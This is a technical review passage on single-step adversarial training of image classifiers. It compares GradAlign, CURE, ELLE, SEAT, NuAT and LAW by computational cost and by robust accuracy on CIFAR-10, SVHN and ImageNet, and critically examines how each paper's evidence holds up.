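Step 6 differentiates the two input gradients with respect to the weights, which requires double backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, runs the network forward to get the loss, then works backwards through the layers. An input gradient is computed at the end of the backward pass, so it depends on the weights through both passes. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the two passes together as a single network of twice the depth. Backpropagation has to go through this whole longer network to compute how the weights affect the penalty.

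Etmann counted the operations that carry values forward or gradients backward through a layer, which usually take the most time. In a network with L layers, an ordinary training step takes 2L − 1 of these. A penalty on the input gradient of the same loss raises the number to 4L − 1. It rises to 5L − 2 if the penalty uses a different gradient, because the step can then reuse fewer results.

A similar count works for GradAlign, which has two input gradients to differentiate. The figures below are approximate operation counts per layer. They include computing the weight gradients, which Etmann's totals leave out, and assume that FGSM and the penalty share the gradient at x.

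| Part of the step | FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient at x | 2 | 2 |
| Input gradient at x + η | 0 | 2 |
| Differentiating both input gradients with respect to the weights | 0 | 8 |
| Loss and weight gradient on the FGSM examples | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 15 |

The count predicts a threefold slowdown, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the same average on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. Most of the extra work comes from differentiating the gradients, not from computing the second gradient. The intermediate results also take up memory, so on ImageNet Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to cut the batch size from 224 to 180 images in the second stage of training and from 128 to 100 in the third.

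This threefold slowdown uses up much of the time single-step training saves. FGSM training computes two gradients per batch and PGD-5 computes six, so FGSM with GradAlign takes roughly as long as PGD-5 training. One reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper wanted a comparison with PGD-3, since the slowdown is large for a method that is supposed to be fast. Another suspected GradAlign might be slower than multi-step PGD and preferred early stopping. The published comparison includes PGD-2 and PGD-10 but nothing in between, so it doesn't show whether GradAlign does better than PGD training that takes the same time.

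Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested running some of the computations in parallel or applying the penalty to only part of each batch, but left both ideas for later work.

### How the penalty acts on a ReLU network

It is not obvious that gradient descent can reduce this penalty in a ReLU network. Such a network divides the space of images into regions, and its class scores are linear functions of the pixels within each one. The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels is therefore constant inside a region and jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off. If the penalty were also piecewise constant as a function of the weights, its gradient would be zero inside each piece, and training could not reduce it.

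Etmann showed that penalties on the input gradient are not flat in this sense. For a fixed image, the gradient of the scores still changes smoothly with each layer's weights until a unit switches. Averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps that still occur at these switches, and Etmann found in a small test that they caused little trouble.

In the one-filter network from the previous section, the filter affects the alignment only by determining which units are on, and a tiny change to the filter usually switches none of them. The penalty therefore has no gradient with respect to the filter and acts only through the outgoing weights. It reduces the weights of units that the noise switches on or off, relative to the weights of units that stay on. If the filter is sensitive to noise, like the Laplace-like one, GradAlign would weaken its influence on the output without changing the filter directly.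 In deeper networks, the penalty can also act on the weights of earlier layers.

### Why the penalty ignores gradient length

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number doesn't change the attack. This scaling also leaves GradAlign's cosine unchanged. Older penalties depend on the gradient's length, so they can penalise differences that have no effect on the attack.

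Suppose an image has two pixels, and the input gradient is (1, 1) at the image and (3, 3) at a nearby point. The loss surface is curved, but FGSM moves to the same corner with either gradient. GradAlign's penalty is 0, while the squared length of the difference between the gradients is 8. If the nearby gradient were (1, −1) instead, FGSM would move to a different corner there. GradAlign's penalty would rise to 1, but the squared difference would fall to 4. A penalty based on the squared difference would therefore be larger in the harmless case.

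Training could also reduce the squared difference by shrinking both gradients. If they become (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), the squared difference drops to 0.04, but the angle between them doesn't change, so GradAlign's penalty stays at 1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that small gradients can also cause gradient masking. A penalty that favors small gradients could therefore keep a PGD test from detecting a collapse.

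But a network also needs gradients that are not too steep if it is to be robust, and GradAlign does nothing about steepness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a bound that shows the role of both properties. They considered a classifier with two classes and approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. If r* is the shortest perturbation that changes the label, its Euclidean length satisfies

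$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2\nu c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here c is how much the loss has to rise before the label changes, g is the input gradient, and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the pixels, which measures curvature. With no curvature, the guaranteed distance is c/‖g‖, so a network with a linear loss can still be easy to fool if the slope is steep.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign without FGSM examples, adding the penalty to the loss on ordinary images, robustness did not improve significantly. The penalty keeps the loss surface linear enough for FGSM to find damaging perturbations, but the network becomes robust by training on them.

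### Tests on CIFAR-10

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks for 30 epochs at every radius from 1/255 to 16/255, without early stopping. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested each network at the radius used in training. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-50-10 on 1,000 randomly chosen test images, and standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, on the full test set. They trained the networks in half precision but ran the attacks in single precision, because rounding errors in the gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

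The comparison also included "AT for Free", another fast method, which updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time and reuses each batch eight times. It needed 96 epochs to get comparable results. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Training method | Standard, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
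| FGSM-RS | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| AT for Free | 77.92 | 45.90 | 48.10 | 0.00 |
| PGD-2 | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16 | 47.76 | 61.38 | 29.80 |
| PGD-10 | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse. At 16/255, every other single-step method ended with no robustness, while the five GradAlign runs averaged 28.88% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.70 points. PGD-10 training was still 4.4 points better. (The lower PGD-10 figure of 30.65% given earlier comes from runs with early stopping.) The GradAlign networks had lower standard accuracy than the collapsed ones but were close to PGD-10, so the drop seems to be the usual effect of making a network robust.

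The case for GradAlign is weaker at 8/255. FGSM-RS trained without collapsing there, and GradAlign improved on it by only 2.5 points. PGD-2 scored slightly higher than GradAlign with about half the compute, since it needs only three gradients per batch. But a score near 48% on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the gap between PGD-2 and GradAlign is too small to rank them. Up to 6/255, all the methods performed almost equally well.

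Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD-2 worked best with steps of ε/2 and no random start. Adding a random start at the same step size lowered its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 to 45.06%, which would have put it below GradAlign.

Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 made no useful difference at 8/255, where PGD-2 didn't collapse. At 16/255, some PGD-2 runs collapsed, and the penalty raised average robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80%. This suggests GradAlign helps little when training is already stable.

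GradAlign changes the gradients that PGD relies on, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack to check for gradient masking. At 8/255, the GradAlign networks scored 44.54%, three points below their PGD result. FGSM-RS fell 2.3 points to 42.80%, so GradAlign kept most of its lead.

The drop was much larger at 16/255, where robust accuracy fell from 28.88% under PGD-50-10 to 20.56% under AutoAttack. That loss of 8.3 points, more than a quarter of the original score, is hard to equate with the three-point loss at the smaller radius, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe both as the same tendency. The GradAlign networks had not collapsed, since a collapsed network would score close to zero. The drop could partly reflect masking, or PGD-50-10 could be a weaker test at large radii. An AutoAttack score for PGD-10 training at 16/255 would help distinguish these explanations, but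 the paper doesn't report one.

### SVHN and ImageNet

SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Networks trained on it with large perturbations tend to predict the same class for every image. To prevent this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion gradually raised the perturbation radius from zero over the first five of 15 epochs for all methods.

At 8/255 on this dataset, FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed to 0.04% and 0.00% robust accuracy. Adding GradAlign to FGSM prevented the collapse and raised robust accuracy to 42.08%, but multi-step training did better, with 47.28% for PGD-2 and 52.08% for PGD-10. FGSM with GradAlign trailed PGD-10 by ten points, compared with 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

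At 12/255, FGSM with GradAlign scored 24.04%, well below PGD-10's 38.32% and only 5.5 points above the 18.50% that a network would get by always predicting the most common digit. PGD-2 averaged 14.30% with a standard deviation of 13 points. Adding GradAlign raised PGD-2's average to 31.26%, about seven points above FGSM with GradAlign, and cut the standard deviation to 0.24 points.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 didn't collapse at radii of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. Robust accuracy was 42.1% without GradAlign and 41.4% with it at 2/255, 30.6% and 30.5% at 4/255, and 20.6% and 20.3% at 6/255. Each figure comes from a single run. At 2/255 and 4/255, gradient alignment declined gradually during training, without the sudden drop seen on CIFAR-10.

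These runs show that GradAlign is practical on a large dataset and does little harm there, but not that it can stop a collapse on large images, so the reviewer's question about random sampling remains open. The obvious test would have been to add the penalty to FGSM-RS at 6/255, the only combination that collapsed, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion report the penalty only with plain FGSM.

### Comparison with CURE and the gradient-norm penalty

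If the collapse involves unstable input gradients, other penalties on those gradients might prevent it too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two by adding them to FGSM training. The simpler one penalises the squared length of the input gradient:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta)\big\|_2^2$$

Etmann traces this penalty to work by Drucker and Le Cun in 1992. The penalty makes the loss less steep at the image but doesn't compare gradients at different points.

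The other penalty was CURE (curvature regularization), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had designed as an alternative to adversarial training. They had noticed that a few epochs of training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of the input-space loss surface. To find out whether lower curvature caused robustness or was a by-product, they penalised curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples.

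Computing the full Hessian would be far too expensive, so they estimated its effect along a direction z from two gradients:

$$Hz\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)}{h}$$

An attacker can move anywhere in the ball, so the step h is deliberately large enough to capture how much the gradient changes over that distance. The penalty is the squared length of this estimate, taken along directions where the surface tends to curve strongly.

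A ResNet-18 trained with CURE reached 36.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Lower curvature therefore seems to provide some robustness by itself. GradAlign without FGSM provided almost none, perhaps because, unlike CURE, it does not discourage steep gradients.

For use with FGSM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote the CURE penalty as

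$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y;\theta)-\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta)\big\|_2^2$$

and searched a grid of values to find the best λ for each of the two rival penalties. These are averages over five seeds on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with standard deviations for robust accuracy.

| Penalty added to FGSM | Standard, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
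| Gradient norm | 77.47 | 46.69 ± 1.27 | 56.44 | 13.64 ± 11.2 |
| CURE | 80.20 | 47.25 ± 0.21 | 62.39 | 25.38 ± 0.29 |
| GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 ± 0.24 | 58.46 | 28.88 ± 0.70 |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at 8/255, with small differences in robust accuracy. At 16/255 the gradient-norm penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average, while CURE remained stable. CURE's robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower than GradAlign's, but its standard accuracy was 3.9 points higher, so it is not clearly worse overall. It doesn't take less computation than GradAlign, because both require differentiating two input gradients.

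Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better than CURE mainly because it ignores gradient length. Their results give this some support. The two methods also compute the second gradient at different points, but moving GradAlign's to the FGSM example made little difference, so the choice of point probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the researchers did not test a version of CURE that differs from GradAlign only in its treatment of length. Some of the gap could also come from a different balance between standard and robust accuracy.

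### Choosing λ

The penalty works only if it is strong enough. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied λ and trained with three seeds per value. With weak penalties, some or all runs collapsed. The best result came at λ = 2, where no run collapsed. Stronger penalties gradually reduced robust accuracy because they constrained the network more than necessary.

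At a radius of 16/255, regularization weights from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded from this sixteenfold range that GradAlign is not very sensitive to the exact weight. This is fair for a fixed radius and dataset, but a weight that works in one setting may not work in another. The 0.2 they used on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is below the range that worked at 16/255, and on SVHN at 8/255 they used 2.5, more than twelve times as much.

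For the main comparison they tuned λ only at 8/255 and 16/255 and filled in the other radii by a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On CIFAR-10 this amounts to

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=0.2\times 10^{(255\varepsilon-8)/8}$$

so the penalty gets about a third stronger with each extra 1/255. No GradAlign run in the main comparison collapsed under this rule, which is good evidence that λ doesn't need separate tuning at every radius. Later users have sometimes kept λ fixed instead. When *SORA* included GradAlign as a baseline in 2026, it set λ to 0.2 for all networks and datasets and combined the penalty with FGSM-RS examples.

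Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose the two tuned values by their results on the test sets rather than on separate validation images, so GradAlign's scores may be slightly too high. The effect is probably small on CIFAR-10, where a wide range of values worked almost as well, and it can't account for the difference between 28.88% and a complete collapse. In practice, a more serious problem is that someone with a new dataset doesn't know in advance which λ is strong enough, and each attempt takes three times as long as an FGSM run.

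### Longer training and larger radii

Because a 30-epoch run is short and might only have delayed a collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained for longer at 8/255, with three seeds for each length. They saw no catastrophic overfitting in runs of up to 200 epochs. With longer training, standard accuracy rose slightly and robust accuracy on the test set fell slightly. This is the pattern of robust overfitting, which GradAlign doesn't prevent.

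Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, with λ = 2 and a lower learning rate. Robust accuracy averaged 17.07% at 24/255 and 12.93% at 32/255, and again no run showed signs of a collapse. But always predicting one class would score 10%, so the networks had little robustness to lose at 32/255. Standard accuracy at that radius fell to 23.07%, and they regard the test there as a sanity check of no practical interest.

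## What other ways are there to smooth the loss surface?

GradAlign is slow because it compares input gradients and must then differentiate them with respect to the weights. Most later penalties compare quantities that take less compute, such as the loss or the network's outputs at a few nearby points. One such penalty, ELLE, comes close to GradAlign's robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in about 40% of the training time. Attacks that change only a few pixels cause a different problem, a rough loss surface in weight space, and the remedy is to change the training loss itself.

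### Penalising the linearity error

On a linear surface, the input gradient at an image predicts the loss everywhere in the ℓ∞ ball. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the error in that prediction:

$$J=\lambda\,\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\big|$$

They set λ to 0.5. In the earlier one-pixel example, changing the pixel by δ raised the loss by 2δ − 2δ². At the FGSM point δ = 1, the gradient at the image predicts a rise of 2, but the actual rise is 0, so the error is 2. LLR searches for the worst δ, while Li and Yu's method, SEAT (stable and efficient adversarial training), computes δ with a single gradient step.

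SEAT uses the error in both the attack and the weight update. The attack starts at a random point and takes one step that raises the error and a margin loss, which is the highest wrong class score minus the correct class score. This moves the training examples towards places where the surface bends. The weight update then lowers both the classification loss and the error at those examples. A variant adds Flooding, which replaces the classification loss L with |L − b| + b, so that training raises L whenever it drops below the small level b.

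SEAT needs one more input gradient than FGSM-RS, which should make each epoch take about 50% longer. Differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights would add more time. Yet Li and Yu timed SEAT at 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 1.3 for FGSM-RS and 3.3 for GradAlign. One possible explanation is that their code treats the input gradient as a constant when it updates the weights.

Li and Yu trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 30 epochs. Under AutoAttack, SEAT reached 44.3% accuracy, or 45.8% when combined with Flooding, compared with 44.1% for GradAlign and 46.4% for TRADES with ten attack steps. They say that SEAT matches ten-step training with 3% of the computation. Much of that reduction comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100, since a SEAT epoch takes about 11% as long as a TRADES epoch.

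Removing the linearity penalty from the full method lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 45.8% to 42.2%, but the network did not collapse. This shows that the penalty adds robustness at 8/255, but not that it prevents catastrophic overfitting. The runs at larger radii, averaged over five seeds, are better evidence of prevention because FGSM-RS collapsed and SEAT did not.

Their theoretical argument is weak because one step in deriving the upper bound on the linearity error sets the change in the loss equal to ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That is true only if the linearity error is already negligible, so the result can't explain what happens once the loss surface becomes nonlinear. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) later published a journal version, *Revisiting single-step adversarial training for robustness and generalization*.

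### Testing linearity at three points

A function is linear along a line if its value at any point between two others is the matching weighted average of their values. Checking this takes three loss values and no gradients. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, turned the check into a penalty called ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement):

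$$E_{\text{lin}}=\Big(\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\Big)^2,\qquad x_c=(1-\alpha)\,x_a+\alpha\,x_b$$

For each image, the trainer draws two random points xₐ and x_b from the ℓ∞ ball, and a random number α between 0 and 1 that sets the position of a third point, x_c, on the line between them. The trainer then adds λ times E_lin to the loss on the FGSM examples.

To see how the test works in the one-pixel example, suppose xₐ is at δ = 0, x_b is at δ = 1 and α is 0.25. Then x_c is at δ = 0.25.

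| Rise in the loss | At xₐ | At x_b | Expected at x_c | Actual at x_c | E_lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2δ − 2δ² (curved) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.141 |
| 2δ (straight) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Like GradAlign, ELLE penalizes bending in the loss, so a steep but straight loss gets no penalty. The network has to learn robustness from the FGSM examples, and the penalty gave little protection without them. On SVHN at 12/255, a network trained with the penalty alone reached 5.07% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 32.17% for full ELLE, though each figure comes from one run.

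For a smooth loss, the quantity inside the large bracket is approximately

$$-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv,\qquad v=x_a-x_b$$

where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels. ELLE therefore penalises the squared curvature along a random line through the ball. In the curved example, H is −4 and v is −1, which gives 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 2 × 4 = 0.375, as in the table. A ReLU network has no curvature inside each linear region, but the three-point test still registers a kink that lies between the two outer points. It can also miss one. If a loss stays flat up to δ = 0.5 and then climbs, any two points below 0.5 give an error of zero. Training averages over many images and fresh random points, so a single miss does little harm.

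Like CURE's penalty, E_lin depends on the scale of the loss, so training could in principle lower it by flattening the surface instead of straightening it. GradAlign's cosine avoids this but is unreliable when gradients are close to zero. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with a very strong GradAlign penalty at 26/255, the network ended up giving every image the same output. E_lin fell towards zero because such a network is perfectly linear, but GradAlign's penalty rose to 1 because the directions of tiny gradients are essentially arbitrary.

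### What ELLE costs

ELLE adds a forward pass for each of the three points, and the weight update backpropagates through these passes. ELLE never differentiates an input gradient, so it avoids double backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18 and an NVIDIA A100, 30 epochs of training took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign.

The operation count used for GradAlign doesn't predict this gap. Each extra point adds three operations per layer, which brings ELLE to 14, compared with 5 for FGSM and 15 for GradAlign. Much of ELLE's advantage must therefore come from something the count leaves out, and parallelism is a likely candidate. The three points don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor with spare capacity can handle them together, while double backpropagation has to work through a longer chain in order. If so, the saving could shrink on hardware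 that is already fully loaded. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw similar total times for FGSM and ELLE with a larger WideResNet, and they name the extra memory as the method's main limitation.

### Changing the penalty during training

ELLE's error was about ten times smaller than that of plain FGSM in the first 15 epochs of one comparison, although FGSM had not yet collapsed. This suggested that the penalty was stronger than necessary for much of the run. The adaptive variant, ELLE-A, starts with λ = 0 and keeps a list of all past values of E_lin. At each training step it compares the new value with the list:

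$$\lambda \leftarrow \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max} & \text{if } E_{\text{lin}} > \mu+2\sigma\\ \gamma\,\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the list, and γ is a decay rate below 1. If past errors average 0.00010 with a standard deviation of 0.00002, any error above 0.00014 switches the penalty to full strength. The penalty then fades until the next unusual value.

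The rule should catch sudden failures more easily than gradual ones, because in a gradual failure each larger error also raises the mean and therefore the threshold. The penalty switched on more often at larger radii, where collapses are more common.

Users still have to choose λ, or λ_max for the adaptive variant, ELLE-A. On CIFAR-10, ELLE collapsed at some radii with λ = 100 or 1,000 but not with 5,000 or more, while 100,000 reduced robustness at small radii. These λ values are large because E_lin is a squared difference and usually tiny. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000 for all datasets. That range is a little optimistic, since on SVHN ELLE still collapsed at 10,000 and ELLE-A at 5,000. They selected λ on images held out from the training set, which is sounder than selecting it on test images, as was done for GradAlign.

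### How well ELLE works

At ε = 8/255, ELLE kept E_lin close to zero throughout training and prevented the collapse that occurred with plain FGSM. It also kept GradAlign's penalty near zero, so three loss values were enough to control the direction of the input gradients. The table gives percentages averaged over three seeds for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. N-FGSM is the variant that adds wider noise and skips the projection.

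| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Standard, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with LLR | 42.18 | 16.92 | 42.81 |
| FGSM with CURE | 43.60 | 18.25 | 52.49 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.66 | 17.46 | 44.35 |
| ELLE | 42.78 | 18.28 | 59.73 |
| ELLE-A | 44.32 | 18.03 | 59.21 |
| N-FGSM | 44.81 | 20.59 | 61.24 |
| PGD-10 | 46.95 | 24.77 | 59.64 |

At 8/255, ELLE-A was level with GradAlign and 1.5 points better than ELLE. The comparison at 16/255 probably understates GradAlign's performance. Its standard accuracy varied by 15 points between seeds, which suggests that some runs went badly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion themselves reached 20.56% under AutoAttack at that radius. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that GradAlign should be able to match ELLE-A, but they could not find settings that did so at large radii. Of the seven values of λ they tried at 26/255, six led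 to either a collapse or a network that gives every image the same label.

N-FGSM is the stronger challenge to ELLE, because it did better than both versions of ELLE at 16/255 without any penalty. The case for ELLE is stronger where N-FGSM fails. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 26/255, N-FGSM scored 3.31% under AutoAttack, and adding ELLE-A raised this to 12.22%. On SVHN at 12/255, adding ELLE-A raised the score from 21.18% to 26.35%. At 16/255 with the smaller network, where N-FGSM was stable, adding ELLE-A made no difference.

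The same contrast appears in longer training. In a 200-epoch run at 18/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD-20 fell to zero at about epoch 30, while ELLE stayed robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call it delayed catastrophic overfitting when a method that is safe in a short run or at a small radius fails in a longer run or at a larger radius. When they extended training to 1,000 epochs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255, N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness, while ELLE showed only the slow decline of robust overfitting.

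GradAlign also collapsed in some of their 200-epoch runs, including at radius 8/255, when they used the default λ with a cosine learning-rate schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at that radius in runs of the same length, so a safe value of λ seems to depend on the learning-rate schedule too.

ELLE's experiments also tested whether it can prevent a collapse on large images, a question GradAlign's ImageNet runs left unanswered. A ResNet-50 trained with FGSM at 8/255 averaged 5.23% accuracy under PGD-50-10, with a collapse in at least one run. ELLE-A averaged 12.40% without collapsing, N-FGSM averaged 13.32%, and the two together averaged 14.58%. Random points can therefore be enough to prevent a collapse even on large images, although robustness remained low. At 2/255, where FGSM did not collapse, ELLE-A was about one percentage point worse than plain FGSM.

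### Penalising changes in the output

Another group of penalties limits how much the network's output changes when the image changes. NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training), from Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, compares the outputs for a whole batch of clean images X with those for the attacked batch X + Δ:

$$\lambda\,\big\|f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\big\|_*$$

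The difference is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it extends in each independent direction. Sriramanan and colleagues prove that the nuclear norm is never smaller than the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose a batch has two images and four classes, and an attack changes both images' outputs by (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0). The two rows of the matrix of changes are then identical, and its Frobenius and nuclear norms are both 0.6. If the attack instead changes the second image's output by (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3), the Frobenius norm is still 0.6, but the nuclear norm rises to about 0.85. The nuclear norm penalty is thus larger when the outputs change in different ways than when they change in the same way, even if the changes are the same size. GAT,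 an earlier method from the same group, penalises the squared length of each image's output change separately.

NuAT and GAT penalise more than nonlinearity. An output that rises steadily across the ball would pass a three-point test applied to it, but both methods would penalise it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe them as pushing the network to be locally constant, which is a special case of being locally linear. That should directly make the network harder to fool, because perturbations within the ball would barely change its output.

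NuAT takes one attack step and uses its penalty in both the attack and the weight update. Sriramanan and colleagues also developed a two-step version and one that averages the weights. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the attack needs the penalty. Its baseline ran FGSM after randomly moving each pixel up or down by ε/2. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 51 minutes with the baseline and 102 with the nuclear-norm penalty in both places. With the penalty only in the weight update, training took 73 minutes and AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 47.36% to 47.06%.

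In their main comparison, at 8/255 and over 110 epochs, NuAT reached 48.70% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.93% for PGD training and 42.63% for GradAlign. However, an output penalty does not guarantee that the loss stays linear enough for FGSM. Both NuAT and GAT can still collapse at larger radii, according to earlier results that Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite. In their own tests with a PreAct ResNet-18, GAT fell to 0.54% at 16/255, and adding ELLE-A raised it to 13.83%.

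### A slope penalty with selective averaging

Jia and colleagues' own method, LAW, limits how fast the output changes per unit of distance. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest such rate. LAW estimates the rate from two points that the attack visits anyway, its random start η and its final perturbation δ:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\|\delta-\eta\|_2^2}\Big(\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\eta)\|_2^2+\|f_F(x+\delta)-f_F(x+\eta)\|_2^2\Big)$$

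The function f gives the class scores, and f_F gives the features from which the network computes them. Dividing by the squared distance turns the squared change into a squared slope. The penalty applies only in the weight update and needs no double backpropagation. The attack has already run the network forward at the random start, so the only extra work is a backward pass from there. This raises the earlier count from 5 to 7 operations per layer, which is consistent with the measured increase from 51 to 73 minutes.

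LAW also averages the weights, but selectively. An ordinary EMA absorbs the weights after every step, including those from a collapsed network. In one test, FGSM-RS collapsed and its EMA had 0% robust accuracy as well. Jia and colleagues therefore check each batch before adding its weights to the average, using the ratio

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{accuracy on the attacked images}}{\text{accuracy on the clean images}}$$

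A useful attack lowers the network's accuracy, so Δ is well below 1. If the network gets 110 of 128 clean images right but only 66 attacked ones, Δ is 0.6. After a collapse, the single-step attack barely lowers accuracy, and Δ approaches 1. It makes sense to average only while Δ is at or below a threshold, which Jia and colleagues set to 0.82. Their formula has this condition, although the accompanying sentence states the opposite. Taken literally, the formula would also shrink the average whenever Δ is above the threshold, so they presumably mean to leave the average unchanged in that case.

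Selective averaging alone raised FGSM-RS's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 46.53% and added about one minute of training time. The averaged weights never feed back into training, so the averaging does not itself keep the underlying network from collapsing, although Jia and colleagues say that it prevents catastrophic overfitting. The average may simply preserve weights from before the collapse and from any later recovery, which would make it similar to early stopping, with the benefit of smoothing over many steps.

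The complete method also uses Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the baseline scored 42.37% under AutoAttack. The slope penalty raised this to 48.05%, and adding Cutout and averaging raised it to 49.22%, so most of the gain comes from the penalty. As with SEAT, the baseline had not collapsed, so the comparison measures added robustness and doesn't test whether the method prevents catastrophic overfitting.

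LAW took 81 minutes and scored 0.3 points higher than PGD training, which took 265 minutes. That difference is within sampling error, which is about half a point for a score near 49% on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with LAW reached 30.12% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.24% for FGSM-RS and 34.96% for PGD training. LAW was therefore almost five points less robust than PGD training there, although Jia and colleagues call the two comparable.

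### How the scores hold up under stronger attacks

The table shows PGD and AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as a check for gradient masking with these penalties. Li and Yu ran PGD with ten restarts, and training lengths differ between the two sets of runs, so only comparisons within a set are fair.

| Training method | Runs by | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Li and Yu | 49.0 | 46.4 | 2.6 |
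| GradAlign | Li and Yu | 46.8 | 44.1 | 2.7 |
| SEAT with Flooding | Li and Yu | 50.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| PGD | Jia and colleagues | 52.3 | 48.9 | 3.3 |
| GradAlign | Jia and colleagues | 46.1 | 42.6 | 3.5 |
| NuAT | Jia and colleagues | 52.5 | 48.7 | 3.8 |
| LAW | Jia and colleagues | 56.4 | 49.2 | 7.1 |

SEAT and LAW lose about twice as much accuracy as the others when AutoAttack replaces PGD. SEAT's advantage over GradAlign shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.7, and LAW's four-point advantage over PGD training almost disappears. Changing the attack's loss is enough to cause most of LAW's drop. A 20-step gradient attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares class scores directly, reduces LAW's accuracy to 51.4%. The gradients of the ordinary loss seem to have become less useful to the attacker, which is a mild form of gradient masking. PGD scores are therefore not a reliable basis for comparing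 these methods.

NuAT looks sound on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy fell from 20.09% under PGD-50 to 11.55% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of PGD training fell only from 28.9% to 25.58%. Jia and colleagues trained NuAT on a standard ResNet-18, but Sriramanan and colleagues' code adds an extra ReLU layer to each block, so NuAT might do better on that network.

Li and Yu also tested the networks with the gradient-free Square Attack, but these results conflict with their AutoAttack results and so don't work as evidence. They report that SEAT kept 51.8% accuracy under Square Attack and that the FGSM-RS network kept 0%. Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't exceed accuracy under Square Attack with the same settings. Yet they report 41.5% under AutoAttack for the FGSM-RS network, and the PGD-trained network has 43.4% under AutoAttack and 37.9%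 under Square Attack. The two sets of results must come from different networks or different attack settings.

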